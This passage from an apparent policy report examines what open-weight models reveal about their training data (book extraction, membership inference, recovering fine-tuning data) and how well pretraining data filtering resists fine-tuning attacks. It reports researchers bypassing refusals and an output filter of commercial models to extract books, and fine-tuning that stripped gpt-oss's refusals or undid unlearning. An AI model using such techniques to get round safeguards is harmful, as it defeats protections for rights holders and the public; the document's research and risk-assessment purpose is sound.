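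They therefore treat extraction as a matter of probability. Let *q* be the chance that one sample reproduces the suffix. The chance that *n* independent samples all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to at least *p* and solving for *n* gives:

*n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)*

With *q* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.5, this is log(0.5) / log(0.99), or about 69 samples. The number rises quickly as *q* falls:

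| Chance per sample (*q*) | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

Anyone with the weights can calculate *q* without drawing any samples. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The tester runs the full passage through the model once and multiplies the probabilities it gives to the tokens in the suffix. If the suffix has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, for example, *q* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

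A closed service usually returns only the text, so an outsider must estimate *q* by asking repeatedly and counting the matches. A passage with a *q* of 0.1% could easily fail to appear in the first thousand answers.

### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used this calculation on 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used. They picked 100 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular and obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

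For each book, they took a window of 100 tokens, calculated *q* for its second half (the suffix), then moved forward ten characters and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. They counted a suffix as extracted if *q* was at least 0.1%, then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell inside at least one extracted suffix. The table gives this share for three stricter thresholds.

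| Model | Book | *q* ≥ 1% | *q* ≥ 10% | *q* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most models had memorised almost nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the Books3 collection, but almost all of a few books in it, such as George Orwell's *1984*. Popularity explains part of this pattern, since websites also quote and copy popular books, but it can't explain why models of similar size differed greatly on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, against 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B, although all three had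 trained on Books3, which includes the novel. Developers' choices, such as how thoroughly they remove duplicates, presumably account for some of the difference.

They also recovered a whole book from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model six tokens from the first line of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, adding only the chapter headings where it tended to stop. The result matched the original almost word for word, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for similarity. The method requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, which people have when they run the weights themselves. The result does not settle whether such a model is legally a copy of the book.

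Extraction can reveal training data that a developer has kept quiet about, which is the more useful result for disclosure. Cooper and colleagues first checked their method for false positives by running it on Llama models with books published after the models' training had ended. Only stock text, such as copyright notices, and popular quotations produced suffixes that came close to the threshold. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only passages that are common online, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

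The researchers then tested DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2, whose developers hadn't said whether they used Books3. All three models reproduced distinctive passages from books in the collection, and the paper concludes that each had been trained on at least parts of some of those books. This does not establish that the developers used Books3 itself, because the passages may have come from other sources.

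Failing to extract a passage is much weaker evidence than extracting it, because the passage may still have been in the corpus, as nearly all of *Sandman Slim* was. The result also depends on how much of the book the tester supplies. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given prefixes of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% when given prefixes of 800 tokens.

### Books in closed models

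Closed models memorise text too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They had no access to token probabilities and little control over how the models chose their words. They gave the model a short opening from each book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

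| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first and the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by how much they leak. For some models, it also shows the best case for extraction. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and the researchers recovered nothing from a novel published after the models were trained, as expected.

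The low figure for GPT-4.1 shows how hard it is to measure memorisation through a closed service. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, which ended the measurement, but it may have memorised the later chapters just as well. With open weights, a tester could calculate *q* for every page to find out.

### Recovering fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data is easier to recover, partly because there is so little of it. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, point out that developers often fine-tune on less than a gigabyte of text. In their experiments, they fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of at most 64 tokens each. One of their models had 355 million weights, which at 3.6 bits per weight gives about 2,000 bits of capacity for every token of fine-tuning data, a million times the 0.002 bits in the pretraining example. Pretraining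 has already used much of that capacity, but what remains per token is still far more than in the pretraining example.

People often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports memorization of about 2 bits per adapter weight on one small Qwen model and treats this as a lower bound. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million weights could store about 2.5 megabytes.

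*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models also readily reproduce their developers' post-training data, with examples from both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The paper compares passages by meaning because trivial changes in format or wording prevent exact matches. It estimates that matching the text alone would have undercounted the recoverable data at least tenfold. Training a base model on the recovered examples restored a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

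Developers gain less from keeping post-training data secret once they release the weights, because a competitor with the weights can recover some of the examples and reuse them. Anyone who trains a new model on the released model's outputs may also unknowingly pass on parts of the secret dataset.

The 2025 paper on approximating data from weights takes another route, which needs the weights from both before and after fine-tuning. Developers often publish both. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives the overall direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. The method then works as follows:

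1. Collect a large pile of public text and have the fine-tuned model label each item.
2. Calculate the direction in which training on each item would push the weights.
3. Choose items one at a time so that their combined push lies as close as possible to the known direction.
4. Train the original model on the chosen items and see how well it performs.

In one test, the hidden data had taught a model to sort news stories into four topics. A model trained on 1,000 items that the method chose from Wikipedia sorted 80% of stories correctly, compared with about 65% for random items and 88% for the real data. In another test, the team fine-tuned a Llama model on web documents and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 3.3 with random items, 2.3 with chosen items and 2.0 with the real data. The method did less well on film reviews, where accuracy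 rose only from 55% to 64%, compared with 81% for the real data.

The method finds a working substitute for the hidden dataset but doesn't recover the dataset itself. In the Llama test, the documents it chose were hardly more similar to the real ones than random documents were. The substitute is useful to someone who wants to copy the model's abilities, but an auditor would learn very little from it about whether a given document was in the fine-tuning data.

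The method also has no obvious equivalent for pretraining. Developers rarely publish the random weights that pretraining starts from, and the change in weights over trillions of tokens combines the effects of too many documents to separate.

### Rare tokens in gpt-oss

Weights can also hold traces of the corpus that nobody would think to ask about. In 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models but not the training corpus. The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, describes the pretraining data as trillions of tokens of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge, and says OpenAI filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

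*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis on LessWrong, starts with the model's vocabulary, a fixed list of about 200,000 tokens. Some tokens are whole phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. This shows only that the phrases were common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, which may not be the text it used to train the model.

The weights help to show which tokens appeared in the model's training data. Each token has its own row of weights, called an embedding. If a token never appears in training, its embedding tends to shrink, because a standard training technique pulls unused weights towards zero. The analysis therefore looked for strange tokens with large embeddings and asked several OpenAI models what they meant. A model receives each of these phrases as a single token, without its individual characters, so a correct translation suggests that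 the token appeared in training. The models recognised some phrases every time and others never.

One of those models was GPT-5, which is closed but uses the same vocabulary. The open weights had in effect shown which phrases were worth testing on a closed model. The phrases that the models recognised also tended to get more hits on GitHub, where some projects keep lists of words to block. The phrases could have entered the training data innocently through such lists, although the correlation was moderate (about 0.45) and they may simply be more common everywhere.

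A commenter objected that the size of an embedding reflects several things, so relying on it would require controlled experiments. That seems right, and it weakens any conclusion drawn from the embeddings alone. The translations are better evidence because they don't depend on how the embeddings reached their size. Still, both methods reveal only a few fragments of spam. They provide no evidence of how well the biosecurity filter worked, which matters far more to the risk of the release.

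### Membership inference

Extraction finds only text that the model can reproduce. Membership inference tries only to determine whether a given document was in the training corpus. The simplest version measures the model's prediction error on the document and classifies it as part of the corpus if the error is below a cut-off. But the error is also low for conventional documents that the model has never seen.

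Stronger versions correct for this with reference models. The tester trains many similar models, some with the document and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. This is too expensive for most researchers to do with large models, since they cannot afford to pretrain even one.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that tries to tell whether a document was in a model's training data. They trained more than 4,000 models of between 10 million and 1 billion weights on public web text. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random document from the training data above a random document from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

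When the team trained models in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the attack scored between about 0.55 and 0.70. On a model with 44 million weights, it scored 0.62 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.74 after two passes through half of it. Repetition makes membership easier to detect, just as it makes text easier to extract. But the team found no correlation between how easily they could extract an example and how easily they could detect its membership.

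These scores come from an attacker with far more resources than most, so an attack with fewer resources is unlikely to work well on a large model. Some earlier papers reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many of them compared documents from before a model's training cut-off with documents from after it. An attack can do well on that test by detecting how recent a document is.

The capacity results help explain the weakness. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the simple attack's success from the model's capacity and the size of its dataset. They tested the formula on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using a score on which 0.5 again means guessing. The attack scored 0.96 when the model was trained on 19 million examples and 0.55 when it was trained on 171 million. The formula predicts that the attack will do no better than guessing once a model has trained on about 100 tokens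 or more per weight. The model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. The prediction applies to the average document, so one that appears many times in the training data may still be detectable.

Fine-tuned models are more exposed, as Zingg and colleagues note in their review. The fine-tuning dataset is small, and developers often train on it several times. If the original weights are public, the tester can also use them as a reference model that has not seen the fine-tuning data.

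Open weights appear to make membership inference only slightly more accurate. Zingg and colleagues conclude that attacks on open-weight models are only marginally stronger than attacks on closed ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that needs only a model's text output. The attack samples continuations of a document's opening and counts how many word sequences they share with the real continuation. This attack did about as well as attacks that used the model's internals.

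Membership inference attacks take fewer queries when a model's weights are open. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates word probabilities from a closed model's answers, which requires many queries to get what a single pass through an open model would give directly. The extra queries are a nuisance when checking one document, but they could make checking a million too expensive.

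### What a withheld corpus keeps secret

Zingg and colleagues call it naive to assume that training data stays hidden if the developer doesn't publish it. The evidence supports them for heavily repeated text and post-training examples, but not for most of a pretraining corpus. At 0.002 bits per token, the weights retain too little of most documents for anyone to reconstruct the text. No method described above recovers the full list of sources, the exact mixture or the filtering rules.

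Outsiders also need to know what to look for. Cooper and colleagues already had the books they were testing for, and membership inference requires a candidate document. A tester can instead let a model generate text freely and search the output for known text, but this tends to find what the model has memorised best. A rare and dangerous document that appeared only once in the corpus is among the least likely to surface.

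The analyst from the previous section wants to know whether a model was trained on an archive of virology papers. If the model recites a page from one of the papers, that is strong evidence that the text was in the corpus. The analyst learns almost nothing if the model recites none of them, because models are not expected to recite most papers, even ones in their training data.

A model that cannot recite a text may also have learned a lot from it. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, they recovered no passage long enough to count, but the model still wrote scenes with the right characters and much the same events. A model might likewise have absorbed a laboratory method from several papers without being able to quote any of them, and misuse depends on the method rather than the exact wording.

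A closed model protects the memorised part of its corpus much better than an open one does, but unevenly. Suppose a service allows 100 requests a day for a given passage. If each request has a 0.1% chance of returning the passage, an outsider needs about a month for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the chance is 50%, five requests are enough, and the limit makes no difference. Rate limits therefore protect weakly memorised text but do little for famous books that a model has memorised almost completely. Ahmed and colleagues often sent hundreds of requests in a single run without meeting any obstacle.

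Providers can catch strongly memorised text with output filters that compare each answer with a list of protected works before sending it. The Gemini service had a filter of this kind that sometimes cut off the text, but Ahmed and colleagues found settings that avoided it. When they checked again in December 2025, three months after warning the companies, their method still worked on some of the systems.

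None of these measures restricts someone who runs the weights locally. Publishing weights therefore also permanently discloses part of the corpus, including any personal data the model has memorised, and the developer can't choose which part. Open weights also help honest auditors, who can calculate *q* for a suspect passage without having to guess whether a model that refuses to produce it has memorised it.

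## How removing data before training changes the risk of release

Weights keep traces of a model's training data, so a developer who doesn't want dangerous knowledge in them can remove dangerous text from the corpus before training, which is called data filtering. This is attractive for open-weight models because most other safeguards act on a finished model, and anyone with the weights can undo them. How much filtering lowers the risk of a release depends on how hard it is to put the missing knowledge back, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest very different answers.

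### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Refusal training leaves nearly all of a model's knowledge in the weights, so an attacker only has to undo that training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that some further training of OpenAI's gpt-oss reduced refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero, and that the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks.

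Unlearning methods go a step further and try to suppress the knowledge itself after pretraining. Mostly they seem to hide it. Tse and colleagues report that some of the best methods failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten examples that had nothing to do with the suppressed topic. Ten unrelated examples can't teach anyone a science, so the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an attacker can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen examples. The sturdiest ones hold for several hundred steps of fine-tuning, by the account in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). (A step is one update of the weights, based on a small batch of text.)

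After filtering, an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge rather than unlock it, because a capability that the model never had can't be reactivated, as Tse and colleagues put it. The fine-tuning data must therefore contain enough of that knowledge for the model to learn it.

A safeguard's tamper resistance is the effort needed to undo it once someone has the weights. Researchers measure it in fine-tuning steps, tokens of text or dollars of computing time, and the choice of unit matters a lot.

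### Filtering biology out of a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a two-stage filter for training data on language models they trained from scratch. They wanted the models to know little about dual-use biology, knowledge that serves medicine but could also help someone do harm.

1. A keyword stage searched every document for technical terms, which another language model had drawn from about 24,000 scientific documents on dual-use subjects. Documents with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training corpus. This cleared more than 90% of documents for the price of a text search.
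2. A classifier stage dealt with the rest. A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimated how likely each one was to contain the target knowledge, and the filter dropped those above a set score. Keywords alone catch a lot of innocent biology, and the classifier lets some of it back in.

The whole pipeline used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training a model.

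The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a final phase with more instructions and specialised material. One model trained on all of the data. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keywords flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. A weaker version used the classifier in the second phase and removed 4.96% there. The strong filter is cruder and also removed a good deal of harmless science.

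The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that never shows the options side by side.

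The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text, produced even lower scores. Scores outside biology didn't drop.

Filtering did better than the other safeguards once the models were tampered with. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as those with safeguards added after training. They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' knowledge of the subject did not increase. This second result may matter just as much in practice, because most people who fine-tune an open-weight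 model mean no harm, and a safeguard that ordinary fine-tuning can remove will be missing from many copies.

These were weak models by current standards. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original test, and never turned them into chatbots. The test measures recall of facts, whereas doing real harm would also take practical skill, planning and materials. An experiment like this can only show that the attacks the team tried were slow, and someone else may find a faster one.

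### What a filter leaves in place

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the right scientific abstract but hardly at all without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, much like the unfiltered one. AI agents that search the web can find such text themselves. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the paper argues for combining it with filtering, but no combination of safeguards held up when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

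The paper responds to this worry by arguing that if a search can turn up the material, the user could have found it without the model, so the model adds little. This marginal-risk argument is right about access to the material, but a model could also help the user understand a difficult paper, and the experiment didn't measure that.

Besides withholding knowledge, the team tried to instill false knowledge by training models on incorrect biology that another model had written for the purpose. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, perhaps because even incorrect biology made them more familiar with the subject.

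Filtering is much less effective against tendencies, such as abusive language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Two other research groups removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data and then gave their models safety training. Some of the resulting models were easier to attack with clever prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these groups and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

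They hypothesise that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A tendency such as rudeness, by contrast, doesn't depend on any particular fact. A model can pick it up from novels, forums and news reports, and no filter could remove all of these and leave a usable corpus. The model may also need to see some toxic text during training to recognise it and decline to produce more.

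*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly interprets the evidence as showing that filtering builds durable safeguards when it removes a whole domain of science or engineering, but not when it targets tendencies or niche scientific topics. It leaves cybersecurity as an open question because attackers and defenders learn from much the same text. A developer that says it "filtered harmful content" could mean any of these kinds of filtering, which deserve very different amounts of credit.

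### Finer filters and active suppression

A document filter must keep or remove a whole document, even when only a small part is relevant, such as one paragraph on an epidemic in a history of a city. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the more effective version of the method replaced them with a blank marker.

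The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and showed no visible loss in other subjects. The effect of filtering also grew with model size.

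The 7,000 figure describes how little medicine a model learns from a corpus without medical text, not how hard the filter is to undo. The model learns much faster once somebody trains it on medical papers. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models this way, token filtering took 13 times as many tokens to undo as a leading unlearning method, and document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

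Removing medical text from the training data didn't stop token-filtered models from learning to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, they declined these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without declining many ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered model was only separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would be enough to refuse all questions on a removed subject, but filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily have them treat two removed subjects differently.

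In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the corpus and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they inserted one step that adjusted the weights to make some of the removed text less likely. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one. These are the results for models with about a billion weights.

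| Safeguard | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

The advantage of suppression rose from 3 times in the smallest models to 20 times in the largest, though the models became somewhat worse at biology. The trend is promising, but 2.09 million tokens is about as much text as fifteen or twenty novels, and every safeguard in the table failed before the attack ended.

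The result in the first row differs sharply from that of *Deep Ignorance*. Both teams filtered documents, yet one model recovered after 0.10 million tokens and the other resisted for 300 million. Part of the difference is probably due to how each team defined recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and a model can get partway there by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of facts. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model was also smaller and would have known less medicine to begin with, so the filtered model had less to learn to match it. A token count is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of tamper resistance without the model's size and a definition of recovery.

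### Protein and genome models

Some AI models train on protein or genome sequences instead of text. Researchers use them in biotechnology, for example to predict how a mutation will change a protein, and usually release them with open weights. Filtering the training data has been the preferred safeguard, because the data comes labelled by organism, so a developer can leave out a whole category of organisms.

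*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes two prominent cases. Developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data of the genome model Evo 2, and a large set of viral proteins from that of the protein model ESM3-open. ESM3-open became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse on other proteins.

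Neither case shows how long such a filter would last, so Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of their own, with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some on all the data and others on corpora without various sets of viral proteins. They scored the models by how well their predictions about mutations matched laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows how much the score improved between the smallest model and the largest.

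| Proteins tested | Unfiltered models | Models trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

Filtering was highly selective, with the filtered models missing most of the benefit of scale on viral proteins but keeping nearly all of it on other proteins. Broader filters worked better than narrow ones, but with sharply diminishing returns. In models with 650 million weights, removing 42 times as many proteins increased the damage to viral predictions only 1.6-fold.

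The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins it had removed, which restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive model to fine-tune, with 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 hours on a single specialised chip and cost at most $79. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They trained each model only once and tested a single design, so the trend needs confirming.

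*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports weaknesses in the filter on Evo 2's training data, found with a set of tests called BioRiskEval. Fine-tuning on some of the excluded viruses quickly improved the model's handling of close relatives it hadn't seen, though the benefit faded with evolutionary distance. An attacker therefore wouldn't need all the data the filter had removed. Evo 2 also had some relevant knowledge despite the filter. A simple statistical model fitted to its internal activity predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as a protein model trained on unfiltered data.

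The correlations in the last test stayed below 0.2, and Wei and colleagues call the recovered ability modest and not readily exploitable. Maiwald and colleagues point out that skill at predicting viral proteins is a proxy, and that nobody yet knows how to convert it into a level of biological risk.

### The price of the missing data

*Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as the most tamper-resistant of the safeguards it tested, while the protein paper concludes that filtering isn't durable, yet the attacks cost roughly the same in both experiments. O'Brien and colleagues ran four fine-tuning attacks in about 17 hours on two chips, or less than 10 chip-hours each. Maiwald and colleagues price one attack at around $50 and conclude that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had a suitable dataset. The two conclusions are compatible because *Deep Ignorance* compared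 filtering with other safeguards, and filtering could cost ten times as much to undo as those safeguards and still be cheap to undo.

O'Brien and colleagues also don't expect computing power to hold an attacker back for long, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. They expect getting the data to be the more lasting obstacle.

Data filtering is easier to reverse for biological models than for language models. Protein and genome sequences are in public databases, already sorted by organism and in the format that the model learned from. An attacker who wants to reverse the filter can download the category that the developer left out. Dangerous know-how in text is scattered among millions of harmless documents, and it takes an expert to judge which documents would teach a model anything useful. The WMDP datasets and tests, which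 are deliberately harmless, cost more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues think a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert time, and that truly hazardous material would be harder still to assemble. They admit that nobody has worked out how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it could do.

Attackers also have to pick out the right documents, and anyone who can do that probably understands the subject already and has less need of a model to explain it. Replacing the filtered material is therefore hardest for the people an open model would help most.

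Filtering protects less than it might seem to, though, because most text that a filter removes from a web corpus is still on the web. An attacker lacks a sorted collection of that text, but the developer has one because filtering produces it. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but held back the removed documents. If such a collection became public, the language case would start to resemble the protein case. For biology, Maiwald and colleagues similarly recommend controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as to the models.

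### When filtering lowers marginal risk

On the invented index, yearly harm was 103 when the model was offered as a closed service and 108 when its weights were published. If a good filter on the training data lowered the 108 to 104, the marginal risk of open release over closed release would fall from 5 to 1, which might well change the decision about whether to publish the weights.

Now suppose the missing data is free to download. One competent team restores the knowledge for less than $100 and posts the result, and the index climbs most of the way back to 108. Or suppose the data is hard to get, but similar unfiltered open models are already in circulation. The index is 107 before the developer releases anything, because a misuser can pick one of those models. The filter can prevent at most the 1-point increase that an unfiltered release would have added.

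Filtering therefore lowers the marginal risk of a release only if the missing data is hard to get and no open, unfiltered model of similar capability is available. An old, weak model trained on unfiltered data doesn't cancel the benefit of filtering a much stronger model's training data.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the second condition was probably not met. Wallace and colleagues compared it with three open rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of their biology tests, at least one rival already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Even if gpt-oss's training data had been filtered perfectly, a misuser could still have turned to those three models. The researchers had tried to push gpt-oss's biology performance to its limit but had not done the same for the rivals, so the real gap may have been smaller than it looked.

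Every developer can point to an unfiltered peer and correctly conclude that filtering its own model would achieve little. But if they all act on this reasoning, the next generation of models will also be unfiltered and the baseline will never improve. Filtering starts to make a difference when most new models are filtered and the old unfiltered ones fall behind. The first developers to filter bear the cost long before that, and they get almost no credit for it when marginal risk is estimated against existing open models.

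### What developers say about their filters

To decide how much weight to give a filter, an analyst needs to know what it targeted, how it worked, how much data it removed and how anyone checked the result. Developers seldom disclose this. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported filtering some harmful content from pretraining data, but that their methods and results aren't public. O'Brien and colleagues looked at statements from several leading developers and found no precise information on any of these four points.

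Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the company did "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. The policies it lists just before this cover hate speech, sexual content, personal information, dangerous content and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Much of that list concerns how a model tends to behave, and a reader can't tell from it whether Google removed any hazardous science.

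OpenAI has disclosed more about gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the filtering focused on hazardous biosecurity knowledge and reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. More unusually, they also report a check on the cut's effect, comparing gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. The two models perform about equally well on general tests, but o4-mini was trained without the cut. The researchers therefore expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but it did not.

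*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites this as a case of filtering that didn't work, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The known difference between the two models is that one was trained on half as much general biology data. The filter for hazardous material may have been applied to both, in which case comparing them doesn't test that filter. Halving the general data was also unlikely to have much effect, since textbooks and papers repeat each other and most facts in the discarded half would also appear in the half that was kept. Wallace and colleagues suggest one upside, that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on extra biology data. That may be true, but the most likely reason is that the model had already learned most of what the extra data would teach it.

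The three accounts compare as follows.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Google, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Dual-use biology | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | Harmful content |
| Method | Keywords and a classifier, with published code | Filters reused from GPT-4o | No precise details |
| Amount removed | 8.42% and 9.36% of documents in the two phases | About half of several biology datasets; no total for the filter | No precise details |
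| Check on the result | The same model trained with and without the filter | Comparison with a different model, o4-mini | No precise details |

A research team with small models can afford to train the same model twice, but a company with a frontier model usually can't, so it has a better excuse for not reporting the last row than the others. Reporting what share of documents a filter removed takes little work. *Open Technical Problems* says model cards often omit both this figure and the computing power spent on filtering, which makes it hard to work out why one filter succeeded and another failed.

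Developers may not discover a filter's mistakes until the end of a long training run, and fixing them may mean starting again. It is also unclear whether a filter that is good enough for one model will be good enough for the next, since larger models may learn more from the few documents that slip through. A company that reuses an old filter on a stronger model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is assuming that the stronger model won't learn more from those documents.

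## Using disclosed training data to estimate marginal risk

Nobody can measure the harm from a model before its release, so estimates of marginal risk usually start from test scores. An analyst gives the new model and a baseline model the same questions and uses the difference in their scores as a rough estimate of the risk the release would add. Knowing what is in the training corpus can lead the analyst to lower or raise that estimate, although sometimes a better test would be enough to correct it without access to the corpus.

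### Correcting a score for test overlap

Test overlap is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a training corpus. In an invented example, a new open-weight model scores 60% on a 1,000-question test of hazardous knowledge. The baseline, the best open-weight model already available, scores 45%, so the new model appears to lead by 15 points. Its developer has published the corpus, which lets an analyst check the lead:

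1. Search the corpus for all 1,000 questions. Suppose 300 of them turn up.
2. Score those 300 separately. The model gets 90% of them right, or 270.
3. Score the rest. The model got 600 right in total, which leaves 330 correct answers to the other 700 questions, or about 47%.
4. Score the baseline model on the same 700 questions, because questions that circulate widely online may be easier than the others. If it still gets 45%, the lead is about 2 points.

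A gap of 2 points on 700 questions could easily be due to chance. The release is as dangerous as before, but the analyst now has little evidence that it would add to what misusers can already learn.

The baseline model needs the same check. Suppose 200 of the questions were in its corpus and it got 170 of them right. It then got only 280 of the other 800, or 35%. If it also gets 35% of the questions that neither model had seen, and the new model gets 47%, the lead is 12 points, close to the original 15. Outsiders often can't run this check because the baseline model's corpus is secret. If the new model's developer publishes its data, the new model may then look less dangerous than it should, because only its score comes down.

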